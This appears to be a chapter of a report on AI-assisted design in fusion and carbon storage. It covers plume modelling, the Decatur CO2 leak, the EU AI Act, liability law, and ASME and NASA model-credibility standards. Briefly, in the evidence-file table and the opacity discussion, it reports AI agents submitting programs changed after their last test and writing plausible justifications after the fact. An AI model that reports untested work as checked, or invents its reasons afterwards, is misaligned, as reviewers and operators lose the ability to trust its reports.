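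The size of this area depends heavily on details of the rock that nobody can see. Suppose an operator injects 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which at a density of 700 kilograms per cubic metre takes up 14.3 million cubic metres. The sandstone is 50 metres thick, pores make up 20 per cent of it, and the gas fills half of the pore space. If the gas spreads evenly through the whole thickness, it covers

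14,300,000 / (50 × 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 2.9 million square metres,

a circle with a radius of about 950 metres. But carbon dioxide is lighter than salt water and tends to rise. If it all collects in the top 10 metres, it covers five times the area and reaches 2.1 kilometres. An abandoned well 1.5 kilometres away would be outside the first plume and inside the second. The raised pressure reaches farther still.

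The regulation requires the operator to redo this work at least every five years, and earlier if monitoring or operating conditions warrant it. The operator's plan must state which conditions would trigger an early review and how the operator will use the data. After each review, the operator either submits an amended plan or shows from monitoring data and modelling that no change is needed. The regulator must approve any amendment, which then becomes part of the permit. The emergency plan and the money set aside for repairs must also account for the new area. The operator must keep the model inputs and data used in each review for ten years.

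The regulation in effect legally requires the operator to keep validating the model. The first years of injection test its short-term predictions before anyone relies on its forecast for later decades, much as the 60-metre drop tested the bowling-ball model. If gas reached a monitoring well two years earlier than predicted, for example, it might be spreading in a thin layer. The operator could then inspect the well 1.5 kilometres away before the plume arrived. But since the operator runs the model and proposes the triggers, the regulator has to make sure the triggers are strict enough.

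### The leak at Decatur

Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an agricultural company, injects carbon dioxide from its plant in Decatur, Illinois, more than a mile underground. Storage there began in 2011, and by 2024 the site held more than 4.5 million tons, according to Capitol News Illinois. ADM learned in October 2023 that tubing in a monitoring well was corroded, and in March 2024 it detected a leak.

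The EPA found that fluid had moved through holes in the monitoring well into a rock layer about 5,000 feet (1,500 metres) down, where the permit did not allow it. ADM plugged the lower part of the well. The company said the leak did not threaten water sources (Anchondo, 2024, *First US CO2 injection well violates permit*), and the EPA later concluded that the leak had not put public health at risk.

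The agency also alleged that ADM had failed to monitor its injection well as the permit required. In September 2024 the EPA (2024) proposed an order requiring ADM to comprehensively evaluate where the fluid had gone and take any remedial action needed. The EPA finalized the order in August 2025, which cleared the way for ADM to resume injection, according to E&E News' *EPA finalizes order on carbon leak as ADM plans to restart injections*. By then the company had a plan to replace equipment on two deep monitoring wells.

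Monitoring found fluid in the wrong place while it was still far below the surface. A plume model that treated the monitoring well as sealed would not have predicted this leak, however well it described the rock. The regulation requires operators to consider leaks along wells, but predicting when a particular steel tube will corrode through is a different problem from predicting how gas moves through sandstone. The well that leaked was there to observe the storage site, and each deep well added to test a plume model is another hole through the sealing rock that somebody has to maintain.

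About five months passed between the discovery of the corrosion and the detection of the leak, and the EPA's regional office learned of the leak only that summer. Casten and Huffman, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to the head of the EPA that monitoring equipment had been failing since 2020 and that ADM reported a second leak, connected to another monitoring well, in October 2024. They want the agency to strengthen its oversight and stop additional injections until it can ensure that such leaks will not endanger drinking water. They are making a political case, but a second leak at the same kind of well suggests that the first was more than an isolated defect.

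### Machine-learned plume models

Plume simulations are slow, and one run is not enough because the rock properties are uncertain. Researchers therefore train neural networks as faster surrogates, mainly to test many possible versions of the rock, find the ones that fit the measured pressures, and compare injection plans. If a full simulation takes five hours, running 10,000 of them on one computer would take almost six years. Running 1,000 simulations and training a network on them would take about seven months on the same computer, and producing 10,000 forecasts with the network would add very little time.

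The Class VI regulation does not mention or exclude learned models. It requires "computational modeling" that accounts for the physical and chemical properties of the injected carbon dioxide, and leaves the choice of model to the operator and the regulator. No public permit decision appears to rely on a learned plume model alone. As with stellarator shapes, the safest approach is to use the network to select cases and then run the full simulation on them. For a storage site, that means simulating the rock properties that the network predicts would carry the gas farthest, and submitting those results.

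A regulator that accepted an untested model could also lose in court. In 1986 a federal appeals court reviewed pollution limits for two power stations near Cleveland, which the EPA had based on a computer model called CRSTER. Judge Merritt (1986) wrote that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not adequately validated, monitored or tested the model's pollution forecasts for those plants. The case concerned a conventional air model, not a neural network, but its reasoning would make it harder to defend a learned plume model by citing its average accuracy on simulated sites elsewhere.

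As with the shadows on SPARC's tiles, a network can have high average accuracy and still make important errors, because most of a map contains no carbon dioxide. The smaller plume in the example above covers 2.9 square kilometres, so on a map 10 kilometres by 10, a network that predicted no gas anywhere would be right for 97 per cent of the area. A useful test would compare the predicted plume edge and pressure with the full simulation, and later with measurements, especially near old wells.

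A fast model could improve monitoring by producing a new forecast every month. The operator could then notice a growing gap between the forecasts and the data long before a five-year review was due, and repeat the full simulation with corrected geology. The model would still miss types of leaks that were absent from its training simulations. If every well in those simulations had been intact, monthly forecasts for Decatur would have shown no leak in March 2024.

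## Who answers for the design: AI law, liability and engineering standards

A fusion licence or a carbon-storage permit sets conditions for a plant but does not regulate the software that designed it. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI itself and classifies many systems by their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses does not include designing energy plants.

### Design tools and controllers under the EU AI Act

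Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Point 2 of the Act's Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the "management and operation" of critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set three conditions:

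- The system must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm to people or property. Software that only improves efficiency or cost does not qualify.
- It must do this as part of managing and operating the infrastructure.
- Its user must be an organisation that a member state has identified as a critical entity under a separate EU directive.

An offline program that proposes a magnet fails the second condition, because its work ends before there is a plant to operate. It probably fails the first too. The Commission gives no example of a design tool, so this is an inference from the text. The guidelines are also only a draft, and the EU's courts ultimately decide what the Act means.

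A program on an engineer's workstation is hardly a component of the plant, and Annex III would also require it to have a role in running the plant. The argument for the opposite reading is that a system can also count as a safety component because its failure would endanger people or property, as the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. A program could create that danger by approving a weak magnet support.

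By contrast, an AI controller that prevents disruptions in a running tokamak that supplies the grid could meet all three conditions, because it protects the machine from physical damage. However, the European Commission would also consider whether a backup system could prevent the damage. The Commission also excludes safety components in nuclear energy production because other EU law covers them, although AI in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant could still be high-risk. The chapter on critical infrastructure does not mention fusion, so it is unclear whether this exclusion applies to a plasma controller.

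Carbon capture is not on the list. The gas entries cover the natural-gas business, so a controller at a carbon dioxide store would probably not be included. A controller on a capture unit inside a designated power station is harder to classify.

Small differences in use can change whether an AI system is classed as high-risk. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about shutting down part of the grid is high-risk, while one that forecasts demand is not. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself remove a system from the high-risk class. The Commission also assesses linked systems as a whole. If an agent wrote new operating plans and sent them straight to a controller with a safety function, the two together could be high-risk, even if the agent alone would not be.

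AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by EU product-safety law and needs an outside assessment. Pressure equipment is one such category, so software that controls a vessel's pressure relief could be high-risk. If an AI system proposes a vessel's shape, the vessel has to pass the same pressure tests as any other, but that does not make the design software a component of it.

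None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. Critical-infrastructure systems already in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

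### Scrutiny that rises with consequence and autonomy

Nuclear regulators have described a way to judge AI tools that does reach design work. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. Applied to fusion and carbon capture, the four regions might look like this:

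| | People can check the output before acting on it | The AI acts with little or no time for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure hardly affects safety | Region one: ranking sorbents for laboratory tests | Region two: adjusting the fans of an air-capture unit |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region three: proposing radiation shielding or the support for a large magnet | Region four: controlling a plasma whose collapse could breach a tritium barrier |

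The regulators place tools that help design safety systems in region three. Engineers have time to check the output, but an error they miss could seriously affect safety, so every output needs robust verification. In region four, checking the output may take too long, so either the AI must work correctly or a more dependable system must limit the damage when it fails.

The regulators also ask whether a tool can introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. A generative model can introduce a fault into a magnet design, and a surrogate model that screens magnets can miss one. An engineer who treats a passing result from the surrogate as final loses the chance to find the fault.

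A use of AI that looks harmless can also affect safety. In the regulators' example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbines. The turbines then trip more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and puts extra demand on its safety systems.

The regulators' document is neither a requirement nor official guidance. In it, they acknowledge that there is not yet a way to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone cannot give much assurance about most AI systems. They therefore suggest limiting what the AI can do by surrounding it with simpler, well-understood systems. For a design tool, a fixed program with limits that the AI cannot change serves a similar purpose.

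Later work has mostly kept to existing rules. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clearer guidance. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, tested two uses of computer vision with companies in the industry. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), its report on the tests, found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with the existing British framework. The Health and Safety Executive, which will oversee British fusion plants, collaborated on the report. The report is not a formal regulatory position and does not cover design tools.

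Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for ONR, suggests that people may find it easier to verify AI output in design and maintenance than during operation. That is true of a magnet, which engineers can analyse and test for months before anyone switches it on, but less true of a sorbent's lifetime, which may take longer to test than the project allows.

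### The engineer and the operator

An agent designed the tungsten tile with the wrong boundary condition, so its surface reached 1,350 degrees instead of 1,150. Suppose an engineer approved the tile, a factory made it, and it cracked in service, releasing steam that injured a technician. Any claim would have to be against a person or company, because the agent has no legal personality or money of its own.

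Engineers must usually use the skill and care of a competent member of the profession. Approving the tile without checking its cooling assumptions might be negligent, but a bad outcome alone does not prove negligence. In the United States, state laws require a licensed engineer to seal many kinds of plans, although they often exempt manufacturers' in-house work. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers from signing plans not prepared under their direction and control.

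That rule raises the question of whether anyone can direct a search through thousands of machine-generated shapes. Engineers have a good case that they directed the work if they set the requirements, chose the checks and can defend the final design, but not if they only looked over a finished file. In 2024 the society's ethics board considered a similar case, in which an engineer used AI to draft plans that turned out to lack required safety features. The board criticised the engineer for reviewing the plans too superficially, but did not condemn the tool. The American Society of Civil Engineers' position is that AI cannot be held accountable or replace a professional engineer's judgement.

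The operator answers to the regulator for the running plant, whoever designed its parts. A contract can let it recover money from a supplier but cannot transfer its licence duties. The operator therefore needs enough information from the supplier to judge the tile for itself. If the supplier will not reveal how it calculated the cooling, the operator can do its own calculation, test a sample under full heat or refuse the part.

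### The software supplier and the EU's new liability law

Software suppliers usually limit their liability by contract. Suppose a surrogate overestimates a fusion plant's output by 80 megawatts of electricity, the shortfall calculated earlier for ARC. Over 8,000 hours a year, at an illustrative 60 dollars per megawatt-hour, the operator loses

80 × 8,000 × 60 ≈ 38 million dollars a year.

If the licence caps the supplier's liability at its 500,000-dollar fee, the operator can recover little more than 1 per cent of the first year's loss. An operator that relies on a surrogate for an investment decision should therefore pay for its own check or negotiate a higher cap.

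Such caps do not bind an injured member of the public. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if nobody was negligent, and they cannot exclude this liability by contract. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

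The injured technician could claim against the manufacturer of the tile. A claim against the supplier of the design software would be harder, because the technician would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Both would be harder to prove if an engineer had entered the wrong cooling conditions. Courts have yet to decide such a case under the new directive.

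Liability may also depend on the form in which a design is delivered. The directive counts a digital manufacturing file as a product if it contains what a machine needs to make an object automatically. A file that drives a milling machine to cut the tile would qualify. A list of atomic coordinates for a sorbent probably would not, since a chemist still has to work out how to make the crystal, and the directive does not treat information alone as a product. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, including some simulation codes that researchers share. A company that builds such code into its own commercial product can still be liable for the result.

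Many losses from a bad energy design fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so a company cannot use the directive to claim for a melted tile, a sorbent that wears out early or electricity it could not sell. The directive also excludes nuclear accidents that international conventions cover. Those conventions were written for fission and generally make the operator liable. How far they will apply to fusion plants is unsettled.

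Records can decide a claim because a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Companies may have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence would not help a supplier whose sorbent released a toxic gas when wet, if an ordinary humidity test would have shown it.

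American law varies by state, and courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat an encyclopedia of mushrooms as a product after two readers ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that faulty software might resemble the charts. A design program is fairly similar to them.

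### What ASME and NASA ask for

Engineering standards show more clearly than liability law which checks to carry out. ASME's VVUQ 70 subcommittee is working on machine learning in mechanistic and process models, but it does not appear to have issued a full standard. ASME's definitions of verification and validation still apply, as does its treatment of surrogate error.

Energy engineers could borrow a rule from V&V 40, an ASME standard for medical devices. The rule scales the evidence needed for a model to the model's risk, which depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A simulation has less influence on the decision to use a magnet if the company will test every magnet at full current before installing it. The simulation needs much stronger evidence behind it if nothing else shows that the magnet's support will survive an earthquake.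 The nuclear regulators' grid is similar, but it uses the AI's autonomy instead of the model's influence.

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the flight, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate how badly a piece of insulating foam could have damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the program's test data. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted this because the program had tended to overestimate damage in tests. The fatal hole was in the edge of the wing, which Crater did not model.

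Under the standard, analysts report where their data and inputs came from, how they verified and validated the model, and how uncertain and sensitive its results are. They also report how others have used the model before and how its developers control changes. They rate these factors from 0 to 4. The standard sets no general passing score, because decision-makers must judge how much credibility they need. Analysts must warn decision-makers if anyone has used the model outside its limits or broken one of its assumptions.

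Because verification and validation get separate ratings, a generated stellarator shape could score well on the first and poorly on the second.

### An evidence file for an AI-proposed design

These standards and the nuclear regulators' principles suggest what a reviewer should be able to find in one place. The last column lists cases where that information was missing or revealed a problem.

| Part of the file | What it should contain | Problem it addresses |
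|---|---|---|
| Data origin | Sources and versions of the training data, known errors, and which data the developers held back for testing | More than 40 per cent of structures failed an error check in most of 14 MOF databases |
| Valid range | The conditions that simulations and experiments cover, and how far the design lies from them | VMEC could not solve any of 50 high-scoring stellarator shapes far from the training data |
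| Independent checks | Who chose the equations, inputs and limits for each check, and what the checks share with the design tool | The agent's tile passed a check that used the same wrong boundary condition |
| Test results | All tests, including failures, their conditions, and how many candidates the search tried | MOFGen's developers reported five successful materials but not how many syntheses failed |
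| Change history | The exact version of the design, model, code and constraints at each test | In 15 failed cases, agents submitted a program that they had changed after its last test |

The file should also record who accepted each result and why. For a sorbent, it would show that the laboratory tested the same pellets the factory will supply, in gas as humid as the plant's. If the factory later changed the binder, the operator could use the change history to identify which tests to repeat. A change to the generative model alone would not require new tests of a material the laboratory had already characterised, because the material would be the same.

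For a small laboratory experiment, a page of documentation may be enough. A plant with a large tritium inventory needs far more, including the raw data and input files, so that another team can repeat the important calculations. Suppliers that want to keep their training data secret can let an independent reviewer inspect it under a confidentiality agreement.

### Should the origin of a design matter?

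Some people would judge a design only by the evidence for it. Two identical magnets behave the same way whoever or whatever designed them, and the Lean proof of the plasma equilibria is valid whichever language model filled in its steps. Existing rules largely take this approach. The proposed US fusion rule doesn't require designers to explain how they arrived at a machine, and ONR applies the same high safety standards to a plant with or without AI. A rule that treated AI-generated designs differently would also be hard to write, because engineers have used optimisation programs for decades. It could encourage companies to hide their use of AI, and it might let a poor human design through with less scrutiny.

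The opposing view is that the usual evidence means less when a machine has produced the design. One reason is volume. Suppose a simulation passes 99 per cent of good designs but also 5 per cent of bad ones. If half of an experienced team's proposals are good, a design that passes has a

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95 per cent

chance of being good. If only 1 in 100 of a generator's proposals is good, the same pass gives

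(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17 per cent.

The generator's design would need three independent checks of this quality to exceed 95 per cent. Two would bring it to about 80.

Supporters of the evidence-only view can reply that this is a difference in track record. A careless human team could also be right once in 100 attempts, and a good generator could be right half the time. On this view, reviewers should ask for the success rate and the number of candidates, whoever or whatever proposed them. But then reviewers need to know about the process that produced the design, as well as the design itself and its test result. A new generator may not have a reliable success rate yet.

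Opacity is a second reason for extra proof, and a stronger one for controllers than for magnets or sorbents. Adelard identifies unclear specifications and hidden decision-making as major obstacles to analysing the hazards of AI systems. An engineer can usually explain why a support has a certain thickness, and a reviewer can test that reason. A generative model may give no reason, or an agent may write a plausible one afterwards, which can make it harder to know which weaknesses to look for. A magnet is still much easier to inspect than the network that proposed it, because reviewers can calculate its stresses without knowing how the network works. They cannot do the same for a neural controller, whose hidden calculations continue to affect the plant.

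The third reason is shared error. The three regulators warn that AI systems used across several reactors could all fail from one cause. As with the untested weapons stockpile that the National Research Council discussed, the copies would succeed or fail together. If one tool made the same serious mistake in the magnets for 20 plants, an operator might have to shut down the whole fleet at once.

Standard human designs and widely used codes carry the same danger, so supporters of the evidence-only view would regulate dependence on any single source. That is reasonable if regulators can see the dependence, which requires companies to disclose their tools. A shared design also has an advantage, because one realistic test can reveal a flaw in all the copies before they enter service.

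The disagreement matters less when the test is strong. If a full-scale magnet test passes 99 per cent of good designs but only 0.1 per cent of bad ones, a pass gives the generator's design a 91 per cent chance of being good, compared with 99.9 per cent for the experienced team's. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise the generator's design to about 99.99 per cent. The difference in starting odds is harder to remove for a plasma shape that nobody can test before construction, so a reviewer has good reason to ask where the design came from.
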